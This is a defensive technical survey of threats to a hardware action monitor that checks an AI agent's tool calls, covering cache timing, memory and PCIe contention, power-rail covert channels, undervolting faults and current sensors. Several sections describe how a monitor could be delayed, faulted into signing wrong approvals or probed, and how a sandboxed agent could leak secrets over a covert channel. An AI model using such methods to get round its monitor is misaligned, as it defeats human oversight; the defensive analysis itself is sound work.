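Gross used similar measurements to protect a key. The system recorded seven components, including the configuration file, the boot loader and OP-TEE, and released the key only if all seven matched the approved versions. A payment gate could receive its signing key this way, so that a system with a different configuration would start without the key. But Gross's security module ran inside OP-TEE, so the boot loader had to store the earliest measurements until OP-TEE was ready. A separate security chip is available earlier in the boot process and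 has better physical protection, though its flaws are harder to fix.

Armanuzzaman and Zhao's BYOTee design applies attestation to programmable logic, where it builds small isolated computers, each with its own processor, memory and connections to devices. Its threat model closely matches an action monitor's, since the attacker may control all software on the main processor, including software in the secure state. BYOTee can attest to the boot loaders, configuration file, firmware, protected program and input before the program runs, and to the output after it finishes.

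Armanuzzaman and Zhao built a working version on a low-end Zynq-7000 and tested it with 12 benchmarks and four applications, one of them a music player with copy protection. This is good evidence that inexpensive chips can support the approach. But the design relies on secure boot and assumes that the main processor cannot read out the logic's contents, and Gross found that the Zynq-7000 protects poorly against readback and later loading. The owner would have to block both for the attestation to remain meaningful.

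Attestation also does not show that a program is still behaving correctly. Armanuzzaman and Zhao acknowledge that data from the main processor could compromise the software inside one of their isolated computers while it runs. Similarly, the payment gate could report the correct configuration even after a malformed order had exploited a bug in its parser. Regular attestation would reveal a replaced configuration at the next request, provided the measurements were new and not copied from startup.

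Attestation also does not cover payments that bypass the gate. The bank's signature check gives more direct evidence about each order that goes through the gate. If only the approved configuration can obtain the signing key, the signature also ties the payment to that configuration.

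## Shared caches, memory and buses

Once the owner has locked the protection units, blocked run-time loading and given the monitor its own clock, software on the main processor cannot change or replace the monitor. But the monitor may still keep data in external memory, reach that memory through the processor's caches, or receive requests over a bus that other components use. The monitor and the rest of the system share these parts, so activity on one side affects how long the other waits.

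One side can measure this delay to learn about the other's work, or create contention to slow that work down. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, lists both harms among the effects of contention on memory buses and on PCIe, the usual connection for expansion cards. They need different defences because a monitor can suffer either one without the other.

### Why a cache hit is faster than a miss

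Caches store data in lines, typically of 32 or 64 bytes. When a program reads an address, the core looks for the line in its nearest cache. If the line is there (a hit), the data arrives within a few clock cycles. If it isn't (a miss), the core tries the larger and slower caches and finally the external memory. *Exploiting Cache Side-Channels on CPU-FPGA Cloud Platforms* (Tiemann, 2020) reports that on one server processor, reads from the last-level cache, which all cores share, took under 100 clock cycles, while reads from external memory took around 225.

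The contents of a shared cache depend on what the programs sharing it have recently used. As *PhotoFinish* (2026) explains, an observer who can tell a cache hit from a miss can infer whether another program has used a particular line. This exposes the addresses the program used but not the data stored there. However, if a secret determines which address a program reads, as when part of an encryption key selects an entry in a table, the address can reveal information about the secret.

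Programmable logic interacts with the processor's caches only if the designer connects it to them. An ordinary memory port carries the logic's requests to external memory without checking the caches, so the reply time doesn't depend on their contents. A coherent port checks the caches, so on a Zynq-7000 a read through it returns any cached copy of the data, and a write discards any cached copy it would make out of date.

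Coherence lets a circuit use data that software hasn't written back to memory. But it also makes the circuit's reply times depend on the processor's recent activity, and the processor's cache contents depend on the circuit's activity. Timing information can therefore pass between the two halves of the chip in either direction.

### Circuits that observe the processor

Most published experiments put the observer in the programmable logic. *Performing Cache Timing Attacks from the Reconfigurable Part of a Heterogeneous SoC* (Bossuet and Benhani, 2021) describes one on a Zynq-7010, a small chip in the Zynq-7000 family. A hostile circuit connected to the coherent port observed a program that encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher, using lookup tables. The program ran on a Cortex-A9 core reserved for secure software, with TrustZone active.

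With the logic running at 250 MHz, cache hits and misses differed by four of its clock cycles. At 100 MHz they differed by only one, which was still enough for the attack, and below 55 MHz the circuit could not distinguish them. The timing showed which parts of a table the encryption had used, which revealed the top five bits of a key byte. Repeating the attack for all 16 bytes would leave 48 of the key's 128 bits unknown, three in each byte. A computer testing a billion keys per second could try every remaining key in about three days.

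Bossuet and Benhani also built a covert channel in which software on the secure core sent a short message to the circuit through the cache. They did not report a data rate, and some bits arrived wrong.

The conditions favoured the attacker. No operating system was running, so little else disturbed the caches. The circuit also had the tables' addresses and permission to read secure memory. Denying that permission would block the attack, but Bossuet and Benhani say that designers often fail to do so. *Hardware-Based FLUSH+RELOAD Attack on Armv8 System via ACP* (2021) describes a related attack on Armv8, the architecture of the Cortex-A53 cores in the newer Zynq UltraScale+.

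Server hardware behaves similarly. Tiemann tested two Intel platforms, one with an FPGA on a PCIe card and the other a prototype with an FPGA in the processor's package. A circuit in either FPGA could detect whether data was in the processor's last-level cache or in external memory.

Recent measurements come from boards that use Compute Express Link (CXL), a newer standard that gives devices coherent access to a server's memory. *Cohet* (2025), a performance study, reports that an FPGA received data from its own cache in 115 nanoseconds, from the processor's last-level cache in 575.6 and from external memory in 688.3. The last two times differ by about 45 cycles of the FPGA's 400 MHz clock, so they are far easier to distinguish than on the Zynq-7010.

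Dörfling (2025), in *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.cache protocol*, confirmed that an FPGA connected in this way can tell whether the host has cached a line, and where. More seriously, the thesis reports that coherent CXL requests bypass the IOMMU, so the FPGA could read any address in the host's memory even with the IOMMU switched on. An FPGA with this access has little need for timing attacks. The only control Dörfling could configure was a single trust setting for all CXL devices, which allows them full access, restricts them to device-attached memory, or blocks their coherent requests.

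These results don't carry over directly to a monitor whose owner controls the logic, but they become relevant if someone else can get a circuit into the configuration. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020) names four possible sources of hostile logic: the cloud provider, other tenants, suppliers of ready-made circuit designs, and the design tools. An owner who uses a private board and shares the logic with nobody rules out only the first two.

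Coherent access has two advantages for an observing monitor. It returns current data, even when that data is still in a write-back cache and a monitor watching the bus would miss it. A compromised kernel also could not use the IOMMU to block a monitor connected through CXL.

### Software that observes the circuit

The greater danger to a monitor is software on the main processor that observes the circuit. Tiemann also measured this direction, on the prototype with the built-in FPGA, which had its own 128 kB cache. Software on the processor could detect whether a line was in that cache, in the processor's last-level cache or in external memory. Reads from the FPGA's cache were the slowest, taking some 50 to 70 processor cycles longer than reads from external memory. Removing a line from the caches took about 500 cycles longer if the FPGA held a copy.

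This did not require a hostile circuit, but the software and the circuit had to share the data involved. Tiemann proposed attacks on FPGA circuits based on these differences but did not carry them out. The platform was an early prototype, and Tiemann suspected its coherence circuitry might still have bugs. The result is good evidence that the timing differences exist, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal anything useful about a monitor.

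Some cache attacks don't need shared data. A cache has a limited number of places for each line, so one side's data can push out the other's, which makes the other side's reads measurably slower. Tiemann found that nearly everything the FPGA wrote to memory ended up in the processor's last-level cache. A circuit used this effect to send data to software at 94.98 kilobits per second. The channel kept breaking down, so Tiemann could not determine a reliable error rate.

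A monitor would leak only as a by-product of its work, so its signal would be much weaker than that of that circuit, which was designed to send a message. An attacker could compensate by submitting the same request many times and averaging the results. For example, if the payment gate looked up suppliers through a coherent port, the cache lines it used would depend on its list, and the attacker might learn which part of the list a request had reached. A gate that keeps its list in private memory and has no coherent port leaves no such trace in the processor's caches.

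Timing leaks are also possible on chips without caches. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Pulpissimo, an open-source microcontroller design. The attacker's program used an accelerator that shared memory with a victim program running on the processor. The victim's memory accesses delayed the accelerator, so the attacker could infer how often the victim had used that memory from how much work the accelerator had completed. The attack needed no timer, so denying untrusted programs access to accurate clocks would not have stopped it.

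This result is relevant to action monitors because the accelerator was an ordinary part of the chip that the attacker's software was allowed to use. On an FPGA system-on-chip, the kernel controls comparable components, such as the circuits that copy data in bulk. An attacker in the kernel might use them to detect when a monitor reads external memory and how much it reads. The evidence is indirect, because Müller and colleagues considered two programs taking turns on one core, while a monitor in programmable logic runs alongside the processor.

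The remedy was to move the sensitive data to a separate memory with its own connections and to restrict the few components that could still reach it. A formal verification tool then proved that the modified chip was free of this class of leak, whatever program the victim ran. The design has over five million state variables, and the longest step of the proof took just under three hours. This strongly supports giving a monitor private memory, although the owner of a different chip would have to repeat the proof.

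### What the monitor's answer time reveals

Software that submits a request can measure how long the answer takes. Suppose the payment gate checks the account, then the amount, then the invoice, and stops at the first failure. A very quick refusal would mean that the account was not on the list, and a slightly slower one would suggest that the amount check failed. The attacker would know what to change in the next attempt, even if the gate gave no reasons for its refusals and shared no memory with the processor.

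The gate can prevent this by holding every answer until a fixed time has passed. That time has to cover the slowest case, or slow cases would still stand out. The gate also has to return the same message for every refusal. With both measures, software can detect only whether the gate approved the payment.

The drawback is that every request takes as long as the slowest one. This adds only microseconds for fixed rules, but it is a serious problem for a guard model. At the speed Qiao and colleagues measured on a KV260, a 500-token input takes at least 3.5 seconds. If the monitor accepted inputs of up to 500 tokens and always took the maximum time, an agent would wait at least 3.5 seconds for permission to list the files in a directory.

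A more practical rule makes the answer time depend only on the length of the request. The sender already knows the length, so this reveals nothing new. For example, all requests of up to 128 tokens could take one second, and all longer ones four seconds.

Even if the monitor always answers after a fixed time, its memory traffic could reveal how long it took to reach a verdict. Traffic would drop if a guard model stopped reading its weights as soon as it finished. To prevent this, the monitor would have to keep up the same traffic until the answer was due, or use memory that the processor doesn't share.

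### How delay grows with competing traffic

When several components request the same memory or bus at once, a circuit called an arbiter selects which request is served next. The most common policy in commercial chips is round-robin, in which the arbiter gives each waiting component one turn before starting again.

Suppose the payment gate keeps its 1,000 approved accounts and 10,000 paid invoices in external memory as sorted lists. A binary search takes up to 10 reads to find an account and up to 14 to find an invoice. Each address depends on the result of the previous read, so the gate makes up to 24 reads in sequence. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds on an idle system, the reads take up to 2.4 microseconds in total.

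Now suppose that *n* other components always have a request waiting, and that each of their turns takes a time *b*. In the worst case, every read by the gate has to wait for all of them:

total time = 24 × (100 ns + *n* × *b*)

The result depends heavily on how long a turn lasts. AXI lets a component transfer up to 256 words in a single request, called a burst. At one word per cycle and 200 MHz, a full burst takes 1,280 nanoseconds.

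| Competing components | All turns take 100 ns | Competitors use full bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 µs | 2.4 µs |
| 1 | 4.8 µs | 33.1 µs |
| 3 | 9.6 µs | 94.6 µs |
| 7 | 19.2 µs | 217.4 µs |

Round-robin arbitration gives each competitor an equal number of turns, but the turns can differ in length. When one competitor uses full bursts, the gate gets half of the turns but only about 7% of the time.

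Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *AXI-REALM*, measured this effect in Carfield, an open-source chip design for cars and similar uses. When an accelerator copied data in 256-word bursts, each memory access by a processor core took 266 cycles instead of 11, and the core copied data at about 1% of its undisturbed speed. An arbiter of this kind treats short requests the same way whoever sends them, so a monitor that makes short reads should be slowed in much the same way when a device under the kernel's control sends long bursts.

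Round-robin arbitration limits the delay, so the owner can calculate a safe timeout. Even if the gate took only 2.4 microseconds on an idle board, three components sending full bursts could make it exceed a 50-microsecond timeout on every payment, and a fail-closed system would then block every payment. In this example, the simplest remedy is to keep both lists in on-chip memory, where they easily fit.

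### Measured slowdowns in external memory

Real memory is less predictable than the example. External memory chips are divided into banks, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Closing one row and opening another takes extra time, so the delay depends on which addresses the other components use as well as how many requests they make.

*Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) reports the measurement closest to the case of a monitor, made on a neural-network accelerator in a simulated chip. Four programs on the processor cores slowed the accelerator by up to 2.1 times when their data fitted in the shared cache, and by up to 2.5 times when it had to come from external memory. The accelerator did not slow down when the programs' data fitted in the cores' own first-level caches.

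A guard model on an FPGA is a similar target. A 2.5-fold slowdown would increase the time to process a 500-token input from 3.5 seconds to almost nine. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because computation limits input processing more than memory does.

But 2.5 is unlikely to be the worst case for a chip of this kind, because the programs only wrote to consecutive addresses. Two later studies found that the slowdown depends heavily on the type of traffic. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (Carletti, Brilli and colleagues, 2023) measured how much three Cortex-A53 cores on a ZU9EG, a chip in the Zynq UltraScale+ family, could slow a program on the fourth. The largest slowdown was about 3 times when the three cores only read from memory and about 12 times when they only wrote, although much of the earlier research had assumed that reading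 was the worst case.

*Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) reports an even larger effect on a Raspberry Pi 5. Three cores writing to a single memory bank slowed a program on the fourth core by a factor of 88. They generated less than 440 MB per second, the lowest volume of the four kinds of traffic tested, while the kind with the highest volume slowed the program least.

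| Study | Source of the traffic | What it slowed | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator* | Four programs on processor cores | Neural-network accelerator | 2.5 times |
| Carletti and colleagues | Three processor cores | Program on a fourth core | About 12 times |
| Carletti and colleagues | Three processor cores and three circuits in the logic | Program on a fourth core | Over 60 times |
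| *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation* | Three processor cores | Program on a fourth core | 88 times |

The factors of 12 and 88 do not apply directly to a monitor in programmable logic, which reaches the memory through different ports and queues. But they show that an owner cannot judge the risk from the volume of traffic alone. A timeout based on a test with the wrong kind of traffic would be far too short.

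The slowdown of over 60 times required circuits in the programmable logic, so an attacker on the processor could cause it only if the owner's own circuits supplied the traffic. A guard model that reads its weights continuously is one such circuit, and it could slow the agent's software enough that the operator switches the monitor off.

Giving the guard model more memory ports increases its bandwidth, but not in proportion to the number of ports. *FOS* (2020), a study of an operating system for FPGAs, measured about 1,600 MB per second in each direction through a single port on a ZCU102, a development board with a ZU9EG. All four ports together provided less than four times as much because they shared a memory controller.

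Memory contention can also carry messages. *MC3* (2024) reports a covert channel between a sender and a receiver on the same chip. The channel required no special privileges and reached 6.4 kilobits per second with up to 99.99% accuracy. At that speed, a 256-bit key takes 40 milliseconds to send and a 1 MB document about 21 minutes. Without making a tool call, an agent in a sandbox could use such a channel to pass a secret to a program that has network access. Moving the monitor's data to private memory would not prevent this, because the channel does not involve the monitor. The owner would have to restrict which programs run on the chip or how they use its memory.

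### PCIe contention

A monitor on a separate FPGA card does not share the processor chip's internal buses, but it may share a PCIe switch with graphics processors, storage and network cards. When several devices send data through one switch, they slow each other down.

*Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) used this effect to identify other customers' work. A circuit on one cloud FPGA observed an accelerator on another FPGA in the same server. According to an overview by Quéré, Méndez Real and colleagues in *Side-Channel Exploitation of DRAM Access Patterns for Fingerprinting FPGA-CPU Environments* (2025), the attack measured PCIe bandwidth and used machine learning to recognise each accelerator by its communication pattern. The attacker needed the right to load a circuit onto a neighbouring FPGA.

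Quéré and colleagues describe work by Tan and colleagues in which an attacker remotely probed a network card that shared a PCIe switch with a graphics processor. The delays revealed what the graphics processor was working on. This is closer to the threat against a monitor because the attacker did not need an FPGA.

PCIe contention can also carry covert messages. Quéré and colleagues cite work by Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer that demonstrated this between virtual machines on cloud servers with FPGAs. Giving the monitor private memory would not prevent this channel or the memory channel.

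Faster links can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) examined NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between graphics processors. A spying program on one graphics processor observed a victim's transfers over the link, and the delays were consistent once the competing transfers exceeded 256 bytes. A short tool call is about that size, though the delays on a PCIe connection could be quite different.

The host program sends requests to an action monitor on a card, so it already knows their timing. The monitor would reveal more if it fetched its rules or model weights from the host's memory, because the amount of traffic could then depend on the request. Storing them in the card's own memory avoids this.

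Delay is harder to avoid. Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer also showed that PCIe contention can degrade communication between a host and its FPGA. An attacker could hold up requests to the monitor by keeping other devices busy. Connecting the card without a shared PCIe switch reduces the problem, but requests and answers still cross the host's memory system.

### Matching the defence to the harm

Each of the main defences works against particular effects, and only private memory deals well with both leakage and delay.

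| Defence | Effect on leakage | Effect on delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private on-chip memory | Keeps the monitor's lookups out of shared caches and memory | Lookups never wait for other components | All data has to fit, in about 3.3 MB on a ZU5EV |
| No coherent port | Keeps the monitor's reads and writes out of the processor's caches | None | Software has to write data back before the monitor can read it |
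| Cache partitioning | Stops each side from pushing out the other's data | Prevents extra misses | Each side has less cache |
| Reserved bandwidth | Little, since memory traffic may still be detectable | Limits the longest wait | Under 2% of chip area in Carfield |
| Fixed response times | Hides how long a check took | None, and adds waiting | Every answer takes as long as the slowest |

Reserving bandwidth means giving each component a budget of memory traffic for each short period and making it wait once it has used up that budget. Benz and colleagues built this into AXI-REALM, a set of small circuits at the edges of a chip's interconnect. The circuits also split long bursts into single words, so every turn takes about the same time. Splitting alone raised the core's speed from 1% to 68% of its undisturbed level, and adding a budget that favoured the core raised it above 95%. The circuits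 delayed each request by one clock cycle.

The AXI standard sets no limit on the time between a write request and its data. A slow device can therefore request a long write and hold the write channel while it gathers the data, stalling the other devices. AXI-REALM addresses this by forwarding a write only after all of its data has arrived.

An owner cannot add a traffic regulator such as AXI-REALM to the fixed interconnect of a finished chip. A regulator in the programmable logic of a Zynq could limit the traffic of other circuits there, but not the main processor's traffic, which does not pass through the logic. To limit the processor's traffic, the owner depends on whatever controls the manufacturer has built in. A regulator's settings also need protection. AXI-REALM starts switched off, and a trusted component has to claim its settings after a reset, so the boot loader should do this before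 Linux starts.

Software can regulate the cores instead. MemGuard, a widely used regulator, counts each core's memory traffic and pauses a core that exceeds its budget. It interrupts the core at the start of every period to renew the budget, and *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (2026) points out that these interruptions can slow a program even if it never reaches its limit. The shortest period in that study's tests on a ZCU102 was 32 microseconds, or over 31,000 interruptions per second. MemGuard also runs under the operating system, so an attacker who controls the kernel, which is the worst case we assume, can switch it off. It is still useful against a badly behaved program.

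*ETM2* (2026) compares MemGuard with two other regulators on the same board and finds that all three protect about equally well. The study divided only 1,000 MB per second, the bandwidth available to the cores under worst-case conditions. If a guard model were guaranteed 40% of that, reading its half-gigabyte of weights once would take 1.25 seconds. At the full 19.2 GB per second of a KV260, it would take 26 milliseconds. A circuit that reads long stretches of memory would probably get more bandwidth than the cores did, but limiting the guard to what can be guaranteed in the worst case can still make it much slower.

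Budgets also don't stop programs from competing for space in a shared cache. *ETM2* found that programs still slowed each other down in the last-level cache. Benz and colleagues saw the same problem when the core and the accelerator both used cached external memory. Splitting bursts raised the core's speed from 4% of its undisturbed level to only 23%, because the accelerator kept pushing the core's data out of the cache. They recommend dividing the cache between the two or letting the accelerator bypass it.

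Ge and Zhang (2024) note in *SnapMem* that many hardware defences against cache attacks require changes to the processor's basic design, so owners can't add them to existing chips. For chips with Arm cores and an FPGA, they propose a memory that uses both hardware and software to resist such attacks. Leaving out the coherent port is simpler if the monitor's owner is still designing the circuit.

The right combination depends on the check. The payment gate can keep its lists on the chip, do without a coherent port and answer after a fixed time. It then shares only the path that carries requests and answers. Heavy traffic on that path could delay a payment but not change the gate's decision. A guard model in shared external memory cannot avoid contention, so its owner has to reserve bandwidth, accept long timeouts or pay for separate memory.

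## Shared power rails, clocks and sensors

The payment gate can still be exposed through its power supply, even if it keeps its lists in private memory and always answers after a fixed time. On many boards, the programmable logic and the main processor share a supply, so heavy work on one side slightly lowers the voltage on the other. Small voltage changes can carry messages, and large ones can make circuits compute wrong results. Many boards also have sensors that measure the current each part of the chip draws. Software can often read them, and the readings can reveal what a circuit is doing.

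### Why heavy work lowers the voltage

A regulator on the board holds the supply at a set level, such as 0.85 volts (V). The current then has to pass through wiring before it reaches the transistors. This wiring has resistance, *R*, and inductance, *L*, which opposes changes in current. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AmpereBleed*, give the resulting loss of voltage as:

voltage drop = *I*·*R* + *L*·Δ*I*/Δ*t*

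*I* is the current and Δ*I* is how much it changes over time Δ*t*. The first term depends on how much current flows and the second on how fast it changes.

Suppose the processor and the logic share a stretch of wiring with a resistance of 1 milliohm and an inductance of 5 picohenries. A steady current of 5 amperes causes a voltage drop of 5 millivolts (mV) across it. If a program raises the current to 7 amperes over 10 nanoseconds, the drop peaks at 8 mV, with 7 mV from the resistance and 1 mV from the inductance. If the same increase takes 1 nanosecond, the inductance contributes 10 mV and the drop peaks at 17 mV. If the current rises from 5 to 15 amperes in 1 nanosecond, the drop peaks at 65 mV.

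These values are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out the capacitors that supply brief surges of current and the regulator's response to slower changes. Zhang and colleagues report that stabilising components keep the logic's supply on Zynq UltraScale+ boards between 0.825 and 0.876 V. A supply at 0.85 V can fall by 25 mV and stay in that range, so only the 65 mV drop in the example would take it outside.

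### How a voltage drop becomes a wrong answer

A logic gate works by charging or discharging the inputs of the gates that follow it. At a lower voltage, its transistors pass less current, so this takes longer. A clocked circuit has a fixed time in which to finish, and Mahmoud, Dervishi and colleagues (2022), in *DFAulted*, state the condition it has to meet:

clock period ≥ register delay + longest path delay + setup time − clock skew

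The register delay is the time a storage cell takes to output its value after a clock edge. The longest path delay is the time the slowest chain of gates takes to process that value. The setup time is how long the result must be steady before the next clock edge. Clock skew is the slight difference in when the edge reaches different storage cells.

A monitor running at 200 MHz has a clock period of 5 nanoseconds. If the register delay is 0.3 nanoseconds, the longest path takes 4.1, the setup time is 0.2 and there is no clock skew, the circuit needs 4.6 nanoseconds and works correctly. If a voltage drop slows everything by 10%, the circuit needs 5.06 nanoseconds, which is longer than the clock period, so a register may store the wrong bit.

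In the payment gate, that bit could be the result of comparing an account number with the list of approved suppliers. The gate would then sign an order for an unapproved account, and the bank would accept the signature because it is genuine. An error during signing would be much less harmful, since it would normally produce an invalid signature that the bank rejects. The gate can reduce this risk by making each comparison twice, at different times, and signing only if both find a match.

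A slower clock also helps. At 100 MHz, the same circuit has 10 nanoseconds to finish each cycle and still works if its signals take twice as long as usual. Halving the clock speed adds only microseconds to a check of fixed rules, but it could nearly double the time a guard model takes to process its input. If the voltage falls so far that the transistors stop switching, the gate fails safely because it signs nothing.

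Protection units cannot block a voltage drop, because it involves no request for them to refuse. A program that multiplies numbers inside a processor core may send nothing to the monitor, but it still draws current through the shared wiring.

### Which boards share a supply

Whether the two halves of the chip share a supply depends on the board as well as the chip. In their survey *Electrical-Level Attacks on CPUs, FPGAs, and GPUs*, Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović (2022) point out that Zynq UltraScale+ chips have separate power islands, which are areas the system can switch off when it doesn't need them. In practice, these islands often use the same voltage, because a board with fewer regulators is simpler to design.

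On the Genesys-ZU, a development board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip, one 0.85 V source supplies the Cortex-A53 cores, the real-time cores, the graphics processor and the programmable logic. In contrast, the ZCU102, which has a larger chip from the same family, allows its owner to set the voltage of the Cortex-A53 cores and has separate current sensors for the cores and the logic. An owner therefore has to check the board's circuit diagram as well as the chip's manual.

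A monitor and an accelerator in the same programmable logic share a power network regardless of the board's design, because commercial FPGAs have only one such network for each supply voltage. The fences described earlier separate the circuits' signal wiring but not their power.

### Messages from the processor to the logic

Gross, Kunzelmann and Sigl (2023) measured the covert channel from Gross's thesis at up to 16.7 kilobits per second, with 2.3% of the bits wrong, on a device whose two halves shared a power network. The sending program used simple, inconspicuous instructions, so a scan for suspicious code would probably miss it.

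At that speed, a 256-bit key takes about 15 milliseconds to send and arrives with about six wrong bits. A 1 MB document takes eight minutes. If the errors are independent, correcting them would leave a useful rate of at most 14 kilobits per second, which is still over twice the speed of the memory channel in the previous section.

The channel needs a cooperating receiver in the programmable logic. If the monitor's owner has reviewed every circuit there, software can still vary the voltage, but no circuit decodes the message. The danger comes from circuits the owner did not write, such as a purchased accelerator design. Gross and colleagues note that the channel could activate a hidden malicious function in such a circuit. The function would need no bus connection to the processor, so the owner can't rule out such a signal by checking the design's bus interfaces.

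The result also shows that ordinary software can measurably change the voltage in the logic, but not that software can make a monitor fail. A sensor circuit can detect changes far smaller than those that would make a comparison give the wrong result, and Gross and colleagues were trying to send data, not cause errors.

### Clock and voltage settings

Software can also affect the supply on purpose through dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which saves energy by lowering a chip's voltage or clock speed when its workload is light. A circuit's switching power is proportional to its clock frequency and to the square of its voltage, so lowering both by 10% cuts that power by about 27%.

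Voltage and frequency settings can carry a message if one side changes them and the other can detect the effect. *DVFS covert-channels in Zynq Ultrascale+ SoC-FPGAs* (Lara-Nino, 2022) describes implementing and simulating such channels on the chip family that most of this research uses. The talk's published abstract gives no data rate or error rate, so the channels are hard to compare with those that Gross and colleagues measured.

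The sender needs access to the voltage regulators or the clock generators. Lara-Nino suggests that an attacker might get it through flaws in the firmware, the operating system or the design tools, and considers Linux particularly vulnerable. An ordinary sandboxed agent should not have this access, but an attacker who controls the kernel may. A separate oscillator for the monitor closes the clock path but not the voltage path.

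Direct control of the voltage is a more serious problem for a monitor than signalling. Voltage scaling for programmable logic is uncommon, but Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović note in their survey that some boards have regulators that accept commands over a management bus, which can also set the logic's voltage. Software with access to this bus could disturb the monitor directly. The owner should find out which components can send commands to the regulators and make sure that the main processor cannot. If the processor needs to scale its own voltage, a trusted component can pass on its requests and refuse any that would affect the logic's voltage.

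### Errors from the logic to the processor

The strongest results are for attacks in the opposite direction, from the logic to the processor. In *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks*, Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues (2022) loaded circuits that waste power into the logic of a Genesys-ZU board. The processor's supply fell from 0.85 V to as little as 0.68 V, and the logic's fell to 0.642 V. The logic's drop of 208 mV is more than eight times the 25 mV that the normal range allows.

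Multiplications in a program on a Cortex-A53 core produced results with up to six incorrect bits, and an encryption program produced wrong output. In other trials, the core stopped responding while the rest of the system kept running. The attacker had to be able to run software on the processor and load a configuration into the logic.

The errors appeared only when the cores ran at 1.59 GHz or faster, above their rated maximum of 1.5 GHz. Without the hostile circuits, the same programs ran correctly at over 1.9 GHz. A user who overclocks a processor and finds it stable may therefore have used up the margin that protects it from voltage drops. In *DFAulted*, Mahmoud and colleagues used errors of this kind to recover an encryption key from software.

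Gross, Krautter and colleagues (2023), in *FPGA Needle*, caused errors on two other boards, one with a Xilinx chip and one with an Intel chip, without relying on changes to the processor's clock. Programs skipped or repeated instructions, and data changed on its way from external memory to the caches. On average, about 10% of the errors could help recover an encryption key. The key-recovery experiments ran without an operating system. With Linux running, the system tended to crash, and an automated search found no settings that reliably avoided this.

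All these attacks require a hostile circuit in the programmable logic, but they still matter for two setups an owner might choose. If the monitor shares the logic with someone else's circuit, that circuit could disturb the monitor as well as the processor. If the monitor relies on trusted software on a real-time core, for example to update its rules, a hostile circuit might disturb that software.

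None of these studies tested whether a demanding program on the processor could cause errors in the logic. Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues mention power-hungry processor programs only as future work, to be combined with hostile circuits. An owner can check for such errors by running the heaviest available workloads on the cores while the monitor processes requests with known answers. Finding no errors doesn't prove that no program could cause one, but the test would expose a board with too little margin.

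### Circuits that observe other circuits

A hostile circuit can also observe its neighbours through the power network. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one circuit recovered about half the bytes of another's encryption key in under three hours. A payment gate's signing key is therefore at risk if the gate shares programmable logic with unreviewed circuits, even if no signal wire connects them.

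Machine-learning accelerators also leak their inputs. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, reconstructed colour images that another user's accelerator was processing. They ran only the first layer of an image-recognition network, to isolate the leak. They then used machine learning to enlarge and recolour the results, so some of the detail in each picture came from that software rather than the accelerator.

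Leaked inputs matter less for an action monitor than for a medical scanner, because the agent wrote the tool call and already knows what it contains. The owner's concern is the guard model's other inputs, such as a confidential policy or other agents' requests.

### Software that reads the current

AmpereBleed is the result closest to the threat a monitor faces, because the attack needs neither a hostile circuit nor a shared supply. Many development boards have sensors that measure the current flowing to each part of the chip, which engineers use for debugging and power management. Zhang and colleagues found 14 to 22 of these sensors on each of eight boards with Zynq UltraScale+ or Versal chips. On a ZCU102 with default Linux settings, an unprivileged program could read the sensor for the programmable logic.

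The method works even if the voltage is perfectly steady. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a circuit doing more work at a fixed voltage must draw more current. A better regulator removes the voltage changes that Gross and colleagues used, but not the current changes.

Zhang and colleagues first ran a test circuit at 161 levels of activity. The current readings followed the activity level almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.999. The readings also varied 261 times as much as those from a type of sensing circuit used in earlier attacks.

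#### Identifying neural networks

The main experiment used a commercial Xilinx accelerator for image-recognition models, whose design files are encrypted. Zhang and colleagues recorded the current while the accelerator ran each of 39 models, trained a classifier on some of the recordings, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

| Reading | Models identified correctly from the longest recordings |
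|---|---|
| Current to the programmable logic | 99.7% |
| Power of the programmable logic | 98.9% |
| Current to the external memory | 95.8% |
| Current to the main processor cores | 83.7% |
| Voltage of the programmable logic | 11.6% |

Even one second of current readings from the logic gave 98.0% accuracy. The memory result suggests that hiding the logic's sensor would not be enough to protect a guard model that reads its weights from external memory that has its own sensor.

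These figures are strong evidence that the sensors reveal which of several known workloads is running. But the conditions were favourable. The classifier only had to choose among 39 models it had been trained on, and each model ran continuously for five seconds. The program taking the readings ran on a different core from the one controlling the accelerator, to reduce interference.

#### Counting the ones in a key

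In a second experiment, the logic ran an RSA circuit with a 1,024-bit key. The current depended on how many of the key's bits were ones, and Zhang and colleagues could distinguish all 17 keys they tried. They argue that knowing the number of ones greatly reduces the search for the key.

For a typical key, the reduction is small, because a random 1,024-bit number has about 512 ones and knowing the exact count removes only about 5 of the 1,024 bits of uncertainty. The test keys also differed in steps of 64 ones, but two real keys would nearly always differ by less than that, because about 95% of random keys have between 480 and 544 ones. The experiment still shows that a secret inside a circuit can affect a reading that any program can take, which is a good reason not to put a signing key in a circuit whose activity depends on the key's bits.

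#### What AmpereBleed did not test

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a monitor's individual verdicts leak. Attackers usually learn the verdict anyway, so it matters more whether they can infer from the current why the monitor refused a request or how close the request came to passing.

For the payment gate, this seems unlikely from a single request. The gate finishes its checks in microseconds, and the sensors' default refresh interval is more than ten thousand times longer. An attacker might try to average over many requests, but a rate limit would slow that attack, and performing all three checks every time would remove most of the difference.

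A guard model is more exposed because it runs for seconds at a time, long enough for an attacker to take many readings of its current. If it stopped early on easy requests, the current would fall, and so would its memory traffic. An attacker might also identify the model and, if it was publicly available, download a copy to test against.

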